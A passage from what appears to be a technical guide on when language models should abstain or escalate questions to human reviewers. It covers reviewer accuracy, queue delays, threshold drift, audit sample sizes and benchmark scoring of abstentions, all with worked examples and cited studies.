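Review reduces errors only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the questions that the system escalates. If a share s of all questions goes to a reviewer with accuracy a, and the model would have answered a share m of them correctly, overall accuracy changes by

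s(a − m)

In the 1,000-question example, the small model withholds 400 questions and would have answered 204 of them correctly, so m is 51%. A reviewer who gets 90% of these questions right makes 40 errors. The model makes 44 errors on the questions it answers, so users see 84 wrong answers, compared with 240 if the model answered everything.

If the system abstained on the 400 questions instead, users would see only the 44. The reviewer therefore also has to do better than abstaining, which with c = 4 means being right more than 80% of the time. At 90%, each review adds 0.5 to the score, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than half the value of a right answer. A reviewer who was right 75% of the time would still do much better than the model, but worse than abstaining.

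Reviewers may be less accurate on the questions a model hands over than on ordinary questions, because people may struggle with the same questions as the model. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call this "accuracy drag" in *Fail Fast, or Ask*. An experiment with wildlife photographs suggests how large the effect can be. Individual volunteers could tell whether a photograph contained an animal 96% of the time. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed other people only photographs that an AI system had deferred, and these reviewers were right about 60% of the time. They still did better than the AI, which was right on half of the photographs because the researchers had picked them that way.

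### Reasoning length as a trigger

Zellinger and Thomson tested escalation to a person on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH. Their system chooses which questions to escalate by the number of tokens the model wrote. To escalate 10% of questions, for example, it sends the 10% with the longest output to an expert.

With Qwen3 235B, escalating 7.5% of questions to an expert cut the error rate on the rest from 2.8% to under 1%, and the lowest rate it reached was 0.5%. DeepSeek R1 improved less, from 5.8% to about 4% at the same escalation rate and to 3% when the expert took 20% of questions. OpenAI's o3 started at 3.8% and didn't improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's optimisation of the reasoning process has weakened the link between reasoning length and error. The error counts are small, since 2.8% of 500 questions is 14.

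The paper assumes an expert who answers instantly and is always right. The Qwen figures imply that the model got about 10 of about 37 escalated questions wrong, so an expert would need to get more than roughly three-quarters of them right to improve on the model. An expert who got 80% right would leave about 12 wrong answers in total, only slightly fewer than the model's 14.

Qwen took an average of 126 seconds per question, so the paper also tests putting a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of it. Llama answers in about 12 seconds and scores its own answer with P(True). Depending on the score, the system shows the answer, passes the question to Qwen, or "fails fast" by sending it straight to the expert. When Llama handled 60% of questions without Qwen, the average time fell by 38%. Based on the two models' average times, the saving should have been 50%, but the questions that reach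 Qwen are harder than usual and take it longer. Adding Llama also lowered accuracy on the questions the models answered from 99% to 93%, averaged over escalation rates from 0% to 20%. This is below the 97.2% that Qwen achieves with no expert.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied what happens when the reviewer can be wrong. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day, but the same arithmetic applies to language models. A simulated reviewer checked 44% of the predictions. The model was already right on 93.05% of these, so review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than that. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time.

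Break-even was so high because the escalated days weren't especially hard. In this study, missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of safe water is worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, while the threshold for a prediction of warm water is 33%. A system that escalates because errors are expensive will send reviewers many answers that are already right, and a careless reviewer can replace them with wrong ones.

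Review can lower costs even when it lowers accuracy. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the daily cost was 1.56 units, compared with about 2.6 for the model alone, because the reviewer still caught some of the high-cost misses. Changing the model's own cut-off so that it warned of warm water more readily brought the cost down to 0.60 without any reviewer. An operator should therefore try changing the cut-off before adding a reviewer.

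The simulated reviewer makes mistakes at random. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard questions, so an operator needs to measure their accuracy on escalated questions.

### Choosing what to check

Yu and colleagues show that if reviewers can check only k answers, the system should send them the k answers with the largest expected gain from review. The gain is the value of the reviewer's answer minus the value of what the system would have done otherwise. Ranking answers by expected gain can give a different order from ranking them by their chance of being wrong.

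Suppose reviewers in the 1,000-question example have time for only 200 of the 400 withheld questions. They get 95% right in the fourth band, where the model is right 65% of the time, and 85% right in the fifth, where the model is right 37% of the time. With c = 4, the savings per review are as follows.

| Band | If the system would otherwise abstain | If the system would otherwise answer |
|---|---|---|
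| Fourth | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Fifth | 0.25 | 2.40 |

A system that cannot abstain should send reviewers the questions in the fifth band, where the model makes the most errors. If the system can abstain, it has already kept the model's errors from users, so it should send the fourth band instead to get more right answers.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, make a related point about answers that users will see unless a reviewer steps in. They rank answers by

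review value = (chance of error × correctability × impact) / cost of review

Correctability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily a reviewer could correct the answer from the available evidence. An answer that may overstate the scope of a finding might have a 90% chance of being wrong but a correctability of only 0.09, and multiplying the two gives 0.08. A figure that may have been miscopied from a table, with a 50% chance of being wrong and a correctability of 1, scores 0.50. If the impact and the cost of review are the same for both, the reviewer should check the figure first.

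The benchmark has 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and reviewers can check 144. Ranking by chance of error left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest possible share with 144 reviews. But reviewers corrected about 102 answers when they were ranked by review value, compared with 43 when they were ranked by chance of error, which reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%.

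Park and colleagues used fixed rules instead of human reviewers to decide whether a review corrected an answer, and they set the correctability of each type of error by hand. The rules don't reuse the correctability values, but both depend on the type of error, so some advantage was almost guaranteed. When they raised the ratings behind the correctability values by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% uncorrected, compared with 88.1%).

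The measure also leaves out the benefit of spotting an error that the reviewer can't correct. This is a serious omission for a system that can abstain, because withholding the answer is enough to protect the user. The review-value ranking left all 60 answers with overstated scope unreviewed, though a reviewer might have recognised many of them as wrong. An operator who mainly wants to reduce hallucinated answers should replace correctability with the chance that a reviewer notices the error.

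### Learning to defer

The calculations above give a reviewer one accuracy for a whole group of questions. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, uses records of a person's past decisions to learn which cases that person handles better than the model. In its simplest form, the system hands over a question x when

P(person right | x) − k > P(model right | x)

where k is the cost of a review. Madras and colleagues trained the model and the deferral rule together, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a training objective that leads to the best rule if there are enough data. Later methods fit only the deferral rule and leave the model unchanged. These suit language models better, since few operators can retrain a large one. Zellinger and Thomson suggest adapting the person instead. They would choose mathematicians with an exam made up only of the kinds of problem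 the model is likely to fail.

A learned rule can do worse than a threshold on confidence. In the river study, two learning-to-defer methods that left the model unchanged cost 1.05 and 1.31 units a day, while Chow's rule, applied to the model's own probabilities, cost 0.42. Yu and colleagues' error predictor ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869, but its cost was higher than that of Chow's rule, at 0.57. The predictor had only 1,195 training examples, too few to estimate risks near the 1% threshold accurately.

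Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built an escalation system for content moderation, where a language model judges whether a post or video breaks a rule. A small classifier uses the token probabilities and the model's stated confidence to estimate whether each judgement is right. The model can also reply that the evidence is inconclusive or that the rule is unclear. Senior reviewers take the cases with inconclusive evidence, while those with an unclear rule prompt a change to the rule, which should prevent similar cases.

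They choose the threshold that minimises

cost = c_mis · E_missed + (c_rev − c_mis) · E_caught + c_rev · U

Here c_mis is the cost of an error and c_rev the cost of a review. E_missed and E_caught are the numbers of errors that reviewers miss and catch, and U is the number of correct judgements that they check needlessly. c_rev is 0.64 times c_mis, a ratio based on reviewers' pay and the customers that errors drive away.

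The formula counts each caught error twice. Catching an error already removes it from E_missed, and the formula then subtracts c_mis again. Ordinary accounting gives

cost = c_mis · E_missed + c_rev · (E_caught + U)

This makes a large difference. For one test set in which GPT-4o mini made 150 errors, the paper reports a cost of $38 with 148 reviews, compared with $127 for trusting every judgement. These figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 errors, so the ordinary cost is about $123 and review saves only about $4. The classifier still did much better than a threshold on the gap between the two most probable replies, which would cost about $219 by the same accounting.

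Review should save little at these prices. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, only judgements with more than a 64% chance of being wrong are worth checking, even with perfect reviewers. The paper's formula halves this threshold to 32%. Bachar and colleagues report similar patterns for cost ratios from 0.4 to 0.9, but they calculated those costs with the same formula.

### Queues and delay

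A fixed price per review leaves out the time that other questions spend waiting. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from escalation to answer is

1 / (μ − λ)

where the reviewer can handle μ questions an hour and λ arrive. If a review takes five minutes on average, μ is 12. The average time is then 20 minutes when 9 questions arrive per hour and a full hour when 11 do. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit. A service that escalated 400 of its 1,000 daily questions would need about 33 hours of review a day, or at least five people working eight-hour shifts.

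*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds this delay to the cost rule. Its system escalates a question only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the extra waiting it will cause. As a rough example, suppose each minute of waiting costs 0.01 and each review takes five minutes. Ignoring later arrivals, escalating a question costs 0.05 in waiting time when the queue is empty and 0.50 when nine questions are ahead of it. In the longer queue, with c = 4, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is no better than abstaining, even if the review itself is free. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that checking one AI draft more carefully also lengthens the wait for every other task.

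Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that as the review queue grows, the best policy is to let the model handle riskier cases itself. This result depends on giving the system only two choices, to answer or escalate. When reviewers are busy, a system that can also abstain doesn't have to show users more doubtful answers. It can say that no reliable answer is available yet, or tell the user how long a review will take.

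Reviews also provide evidence of how reliable the model is, but only on the questions the system escalates. If the first few answers reviewed at some confidence level all happen to be right, a system that relies on this record will stop escalating such answers, and will never detect it if most of the later ones are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. They tested the method with Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, using experts who, like those in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, were always right. When reviewers couldn't keep up with demand, their method did much better than one that ignored the queue.

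### How real reviewers perform

Few experiments have real people decide the escalated cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is the most useful one for language models. Reviewers checked whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, people decided instead. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, with people's verdicts decided by majority vote.

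| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI checker, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they were more accurate on the sentences they received. With between five and six people judging each sentence, at about 25 judgements an hour, the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours of human work and yield 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be slightly smaller.

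Jain and colleagues then compared different ways of helping reviewers. Showing the AI's search results and selected quotations raised reviewers' individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made reviewers significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on about 40% of the low-confidence sentences, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

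Bondi and colleagues also found that people judged wildlife photographs less accurately when they saw the AI's prediction (57.8%) than when they didn't (60.2%). Accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when people were told only that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they were given no message at all.

Doctors also tend to trust wrong suggestions, although the trials that show this didn't test escalation. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

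Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

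A reviewer who sees the model's doubtful answer may therefore approve it, and the user then receives a hallucinated answer that a person has endorsed. The safest design on this evidence is to show reviewers the question and sources but withhold the model's answer at least until they have written their own. This takes longer than approving a draft, so the operator has to allow for the extra time when working out how many questions reviewers can handle. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) instead describes a system that sends clinicians guidance from a language model along with the medical reports the model is unsure how to classify. A pilot study found the system effective, but such guidance needs a separate test on cases where the model is wrong.

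The best form of help can also change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of people, individual accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer made a measurable difference on low-confidence sentences, and showing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made reviewers less accurate. An operator who gives reviewers such help should keep sending some questions without it and compare the results.

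## Keeping the trigger reliable when questions or models change

An operator sets a trigger using labelled questions from one period and one version of the model. If users start asking different questions, or the model changes, the selective risk measured in testing no longer applies. The failure is hard to notice, because a hallucinated answer that passes the threshold looks like any other answer.

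### New kinds of question

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a small model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. It got 81% of new SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in five other datasets, which included news and trivia. They then tested it on several mixtures, each time with an even mix of questions from SQuAD and one of the other datasets.

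The model's own probability was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high. At a probability of 0.6, about 80% of its answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 45% of its answers to the unfamiliar ones. If a wrong answer cancels four right ones (c = 4), answering at that probability breaks even on the SQuAD questions but loses an average of 1.75 points on each unfamiliar one, and a threshold on the probability can't tell the two groups apart.

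Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a selector to predict whether each answer was right from the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of the selector's training questions came from SQuAD and half from one other dataset, always a different one from the dataset used in the test. The figures in the table are averages over 20 pairings of datasets.

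| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Selector trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Selector trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training on a second dataset helped even though the test questions came from a third, and it helped most when those two datasets were similar. But these figures assume that the operator knows which threshold gives 80% accuracy on the new mixture. In practice, the operator has to keep the old threshold until new labels arrive.

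Terven and colleagues tested this harder case by moving their scores from trivia to real Google searches without refitting. At a threshold of 0.65, the trained selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 15%, but it still accepted too many wrong answers for answering to be worthwhile. Recalibrated P(True) did worse, with coverage falling from 40% to 21% and 63.2% of its accepted answers wrong. Both scores were lower on the harder questions, but not by enough to screen out enough wrong answers. An unexplained fall in coverage is therefore a warning sign, even though the system appears more cautious.

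Training on varied questions still seems to help current models. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options under ten kinds of change, such as new subjects, different proportions of right answers and reworded options. They set thresholds to keep selective risk below 10% with 90% confidence, so about 3 failures in 27 tests would be unsurprising even without any change. Selective risk exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when they used a score trained partly on two other unfamiliar datasets, compared with 5 to 15 when they used the model's highest probability.

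Saeed and colleagues did not include a question's unfamiliarity in their score because models get some unfamiliar questions right and some familiar ones confidently wrong. They used it instead to choose between thresholds, but this made little difference.

Some thresholds transfer to new questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and applied them to another, and the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets. The two benchmarks test similar abilities, which probably helped. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy for larger changes, a method that gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones and is more conservative when few do. The method needs no new labels, but it can fail if similar-looking questions have different error rates.

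### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) showed that checking only the questions that look hard was risky with the models of 2020 to 2023. They tested 32 models from three families on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks, and rated each question by how hard people expected it to be. The models made more errors on questions people expected to be harder, but no level of difficulty was free of errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

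The models also didn't abstain more as questions got harder. Later versions gave more right answers than earlier ones, but more wrong answers too, because they declined far less often. Some of the earlier "avoidance" was text that didn't address the question, so the drop in avoidance was partly a drop in useless output. Even so, users saw more plausible errors, and the people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

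Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, proposes combining a confidence threshold with how difficult questions are for humans to define a "safe operating area", where users would get either a right answer or "I don't know". The two-page paper describes work in progress and shows how different thresholds change one model's arithmetic results, but it doesn't yet establish that such an area exists.

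An operator could test for one by measuring selective risk separately at each level of human difficulty. This takes many labels. To show with 95% confidence that selective risk on easy questions is below 1%, the operator would need 299 audited answers without a single error.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but still too many to ignore. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

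These errors seem to be scattered. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four variants correctly would get all four right 88.5% of the time, close to the observed average. The best models also got at least one variant right in every group, so they had the necessary ability. A predictor that sees only the question would probably predict success on every variant and miss these errors. Asking the question in several wordings and abstaining when the answers differ might catch more of them, but the model would have to generate extra answers.

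Models fail less often on ordinary easy questions than these results suggest, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five models got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only service should give fewer wrong answers.

### When the model changes

An old threshold can work less well with a better model. In the 1,000-question example, the system answers 600 questions, 44 of them wrongly. Suppose a new version of the model gets 800 questions right instead of 760, but also gives higher scores, so that 750 answers pass the old threshold and 75 of them are wrong. Selective risk would rise from 7.3% to 10%. The first visible sign would be a jump in coverage from 60% to 75%.

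The probe that Zhu and colleagues trained on one model's activations did no better than guessing on another model's. A change of settings can also matter, since probes predicted success less well when models reasoned for longer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that their thresholds still worked after they compressed a model by storing its weights less precisely, but needed recalibrating when the prompt changed.

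Testing only the new model's accuracy isn't enough. Saeed and colleagues cite work in which repeated fine-tuning broke a conformal guarantee before accuracy fell, and recalibrating after each round fixed it. Their own system trains an updated model when labels for a new kind of question arrive. It keeps the update only if the new version

- beats the current one on held-out questions of the new kind, by a statistical test
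- loses no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on older kinds.

The system then calculates a new threshold for the new kind of question. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this gave higher accuracy than five other updating methods. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the strict test resulted in accuracy 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than the alternatives.

An operator who rents a model can't control its training and may not learn about every change. They can keep a fixed set of labelled questions, run the model on it on a schedule and after every announced update, and check whether coverage and selective risk at the current threshold have changed. If the service offers fixed versions, the operator can stay on the old version until they have a threshold for the new one.

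### Uneven effects across groups

Abstention can reduce errors on average while doing little for the people or topics with the most errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In a task that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, having the model abstain on half the examples raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. The worst group's error rate went from about 1.5 times the second-worst group's to 5 times. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

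This happens when a model relies on a misleading cue. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube in an X-ray. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be untreated. Raising the confidence threshold removes uncertain answers about other patients before it removes these errors. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate across groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group. That training requires group labels, which operators often don't have.

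Because risk varies by topic, the overall figure also depends on the mix of questions users ask. In the earlier example, 60 of the 600 answers were about drug doses, and selective risk was 30% on those and 4.8% on the rest. If 180 of the 600 were about drug doses, overall selective risk would rise from 7.3% to 12.4%, even though neither group of questions had become harder.

Salem and colleagues found the same problem in language models. After the mix of groups changed, a single threshold meant to limit errors to 10% exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds for groups defined partly by difficulty. On one set of science questions, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the same two models either abstained on everything or still slightly exceeded the limit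 in some group. Separate thresholds are therefore easiest to justify for a few topics where errors do serious harm.

### Passing a test by luck

A trigger can also break its limits when nothing has changed. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied the practice of testing many routers and choosing the cheapest one that meets a risk limit and a minimum coverage. They used recorded answers from RouterBench, with 20% of the questions for building the routers, 20% for choosing one, and 60% for checking the choice.

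The cheapest router that passed often did so by luck, because cheap routers tend to be close to the limits and choosing the cheapest of many favours those whose results happened to look good. The table shows how often each selection rule put a router into service and how often that router then broke a limit.

| Selection rule | Put into service | Later broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes | 91.8% | 32.2% |
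| Cheapest on one sample, then tested on another | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Must pass by 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Must pass by 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Must pass by 5 points after allowing for sampling error | 85.8% | 0.7% |

The routers that broke a limit after passing the simplest test missed it by an average of 3.15 percentage points. In more than half of these failures, only coverage fell short, so users got more abstentions than promised but not more wrong answers. Hu and colleagues found a similar failure rate, 34%, with routers trained to choose a model based on the text of each question.

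A safety margin prevents most of these failures, but it leads to the choice of more expensive routers. Those chosen by the last rule cost more than twice as much per question on average, though the two averages cover different sets of cases. Using more test questions also reduces failures. With a 5-point margin, quadrupling their number cut the share of all decisions that ended in a failed router from 10.7% to 3.2%. The questions used to count failures came from the same source as the test questions, so live traffic could produce more failures.

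### A monitoring routine

Coverage is the easiest thing to monitor because it needs no labels. If a service receives 1,000 questions a day and normally answers 60% of them, chance alone will usually keep daily coverage between 57% and 63%, so a day at 66% is worth investigating. The operator should also track the mix of topics. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, a check on how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of changes in the proportions of right answers. Checks on confidence and on the text itself had missed these changes.

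Selective risk can rise while coverage stays the same, so someone also has to grade a random sample of the answers users saw. Suppose selective risk is normally p₀ and the operator wants to notice a rise to p₁. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise, the number of answers to audit is roughly

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise from 3% to 6%, this gives

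n = [(0.281 + 0.200) / 0.03]² ≈ 257

Because errors come in whole numbers, a slightly larger sample is safer. An operator can audit 300 answers and raise an alarm at 15 or more errors. An exact calculation gives a 3.9% chance of a false alarm if selective risk is still 3%, and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has risen to 6%. Detecting that rise 95% of the time takes about 500 answers, and detecting a rise from 3% to 4% even 80% of the time takes about 2,000.

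Auditing 300 answers at ten a day would take a month. If the service gives 600 answers a day and its error rate rises from 3% to 6% at the start of that month, users would see about 540 extra wrong answers before the audit was complete. Monthly audits also have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so the operator should confirm an alarm with a second sample before rebuilding anything.

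Each topic needs its own sample of about 300 to detect the same rise, which is too many for most services. The operator can audit the most dangerous topics more heavily, then weight each topic by its share of traffic to estimate the overall risk.

Grading has to be accurate too. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of right answers, a true selective risk of 3% will look like 5.9%, and the operator will see a false rise in risk. Graders shouldn't see the confidence score because it could influence their verdicts.

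The operator should also grade a random sample of withheld answers, especially those just below the threshold. With c = 4, if more than 80% of these are right, the threshold is too strict. Refitting the score also requires these grades, because the answers users saw provide no evidence about accuracy below the threshold.

After a confirmed alarm, the operator can use the audited answers to find out what needs fixing. If the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as before, the operator can keep it and recalibrate it or move the threshold. If the ranking has worsened, as measured by AUROC, the operator needs to retrain the probe or selector on fresh questions, then set the threshold on a separate labelled sample. In the meantime, the system can switch to a stricter threshold, as Saeed and colleagues' system does after an alarm, and answer fewer questions.

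## Testing whether fewer hallucinated answers reach users

Monitoring can show that a trigger still works as it did in testing, but not that it was worth adding. To judge that, an operator has to estimate how many hallucinated answers users would have seen without the trigger, and how much of the reduction came from picking out wrong answers rather than from answering fewer questions.

### The random-withholding baseline

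In the 1,000-question example, the model gives 240 wrong answers if it answers everything. Withholding 400 answers at random would remove about 96 of the wrong ones, so about 144 would still reach users. The score-based trigger also withholds 400 answers, but it removes 196 wrong ones and leaves only 44. It also withholds fewer right answers, 204 compared with about 304 for random withholding.

An operator can calculate this baseline without running it:

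wrong answers left = wrong answers before × (coverage after / coverage before)

The calculation gives an average, and a random draw will vary around it. If the system keeps n of N answers and a share p of the N are wrong, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers kept is

√(n p (1 − p) (N − n) / (N − 1))

In the example this is 6.6, so random withholding would nearly always leave between 130 and 158 wrong answers, and 44 can't be luck. A test with 100 questions is much less informative. If 24 answers are wrong and the system keeps 60, random withholding would usually leave between 10 and 18 wrong ones, so a trigger that left 11 would provide very little evidence that it works better than chance.

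### The hidden value of an abstention

An abstention is neither right nor wrong, but Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions has to give it some value compared with the other two. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention v. Each common score then ranks systems by

share right + v × share declined

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, counts an abstention as a wrong answer (v = 0). The hallucination rate, here the share of all questions answered wrongly, counts an abstention as a right answer (v = 1). Accuracy minus the hallucination rate counts an abstention as halfway between the two (v = 0.5).

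Each of these values corresponds to an error cost c under the cost rule, because v = c / (1 + c). Anyone who ranks systems by accuracy therefore assumes that a wrong answer does no harm. Ranking them by the difference means assuming that a wrong answer cancels one right answer, and ranking them by hallucination rate means assuming that no number of right answers could make up for a wrong one. The table gives these scores for four policies in the 1,000-question example.

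| Policy | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Difference | Selective risk | Total score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 76.0% | 24.0% | 52.0 | 24.0% | −200 |
| Withhold 400 at random | 45.6% | 14.4% | 31.2 | 24.0% | −120 |
| Withhold 400 by score | 55.6% | 4.4% | 51.2 | 7.3% | 380 |
| Never answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

Answering every question gives the highest accuracy, and never answering gives the lowest hallucination rate. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy puts answering everything slightly ahead of the trigger, but the trigger scores far better if each wrong answer cancels four right ones. Selective risk correctly shows no benefit from withholding answers at random, but it leaves out how many questions the system declined. A test report therefore needs at least two numbers, and the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined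 are enough to calculate every score in the table.

Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination either. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports it alongside accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if they are all right.

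AUROC is closer to what an operator needs, but it measures only the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer more accurately, the area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score. In many of those 28, AUROC fell, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the worse ranking.

### The argument that benchmarks reward guessing

Developers who choose models by accuracy will tend to choose models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, September 2025) uses this to explain why hallucination persists. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument covers how false answers arise and why later training doesn't remove them.

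A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The paper compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. It imagines a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and treats the model as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

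error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is small too. If nothing in the training data reveals someone's birthday, no classifier can recognise the right date, and a pretrained model that answers will usually be wrong.

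The paper also derives a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is weaker for small training sets because the full version subtracts (35 + 6 ln N) / √N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

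Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but the paper argues that their benchmarks undermine this by rewarding guesses over abstentions. When a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so an abstention could score less than a hallucinated answer.

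Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer, instead of creating more hallucination tests. They call this an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. Testers can also check whether its answer rate changes with the penalty.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Their main illustration compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions they also used to test stated thresholds. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* took its figures from the GPT-5 system card, the company's report on the model's tests. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models, with and without an instruction to make a best guess.

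| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, system card | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini, system card | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini, later run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, later run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

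o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini in both ordinary tests, but it gave roughly three to four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in ordinary testing therefore came from declining questions, and a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked it lower for doing so.

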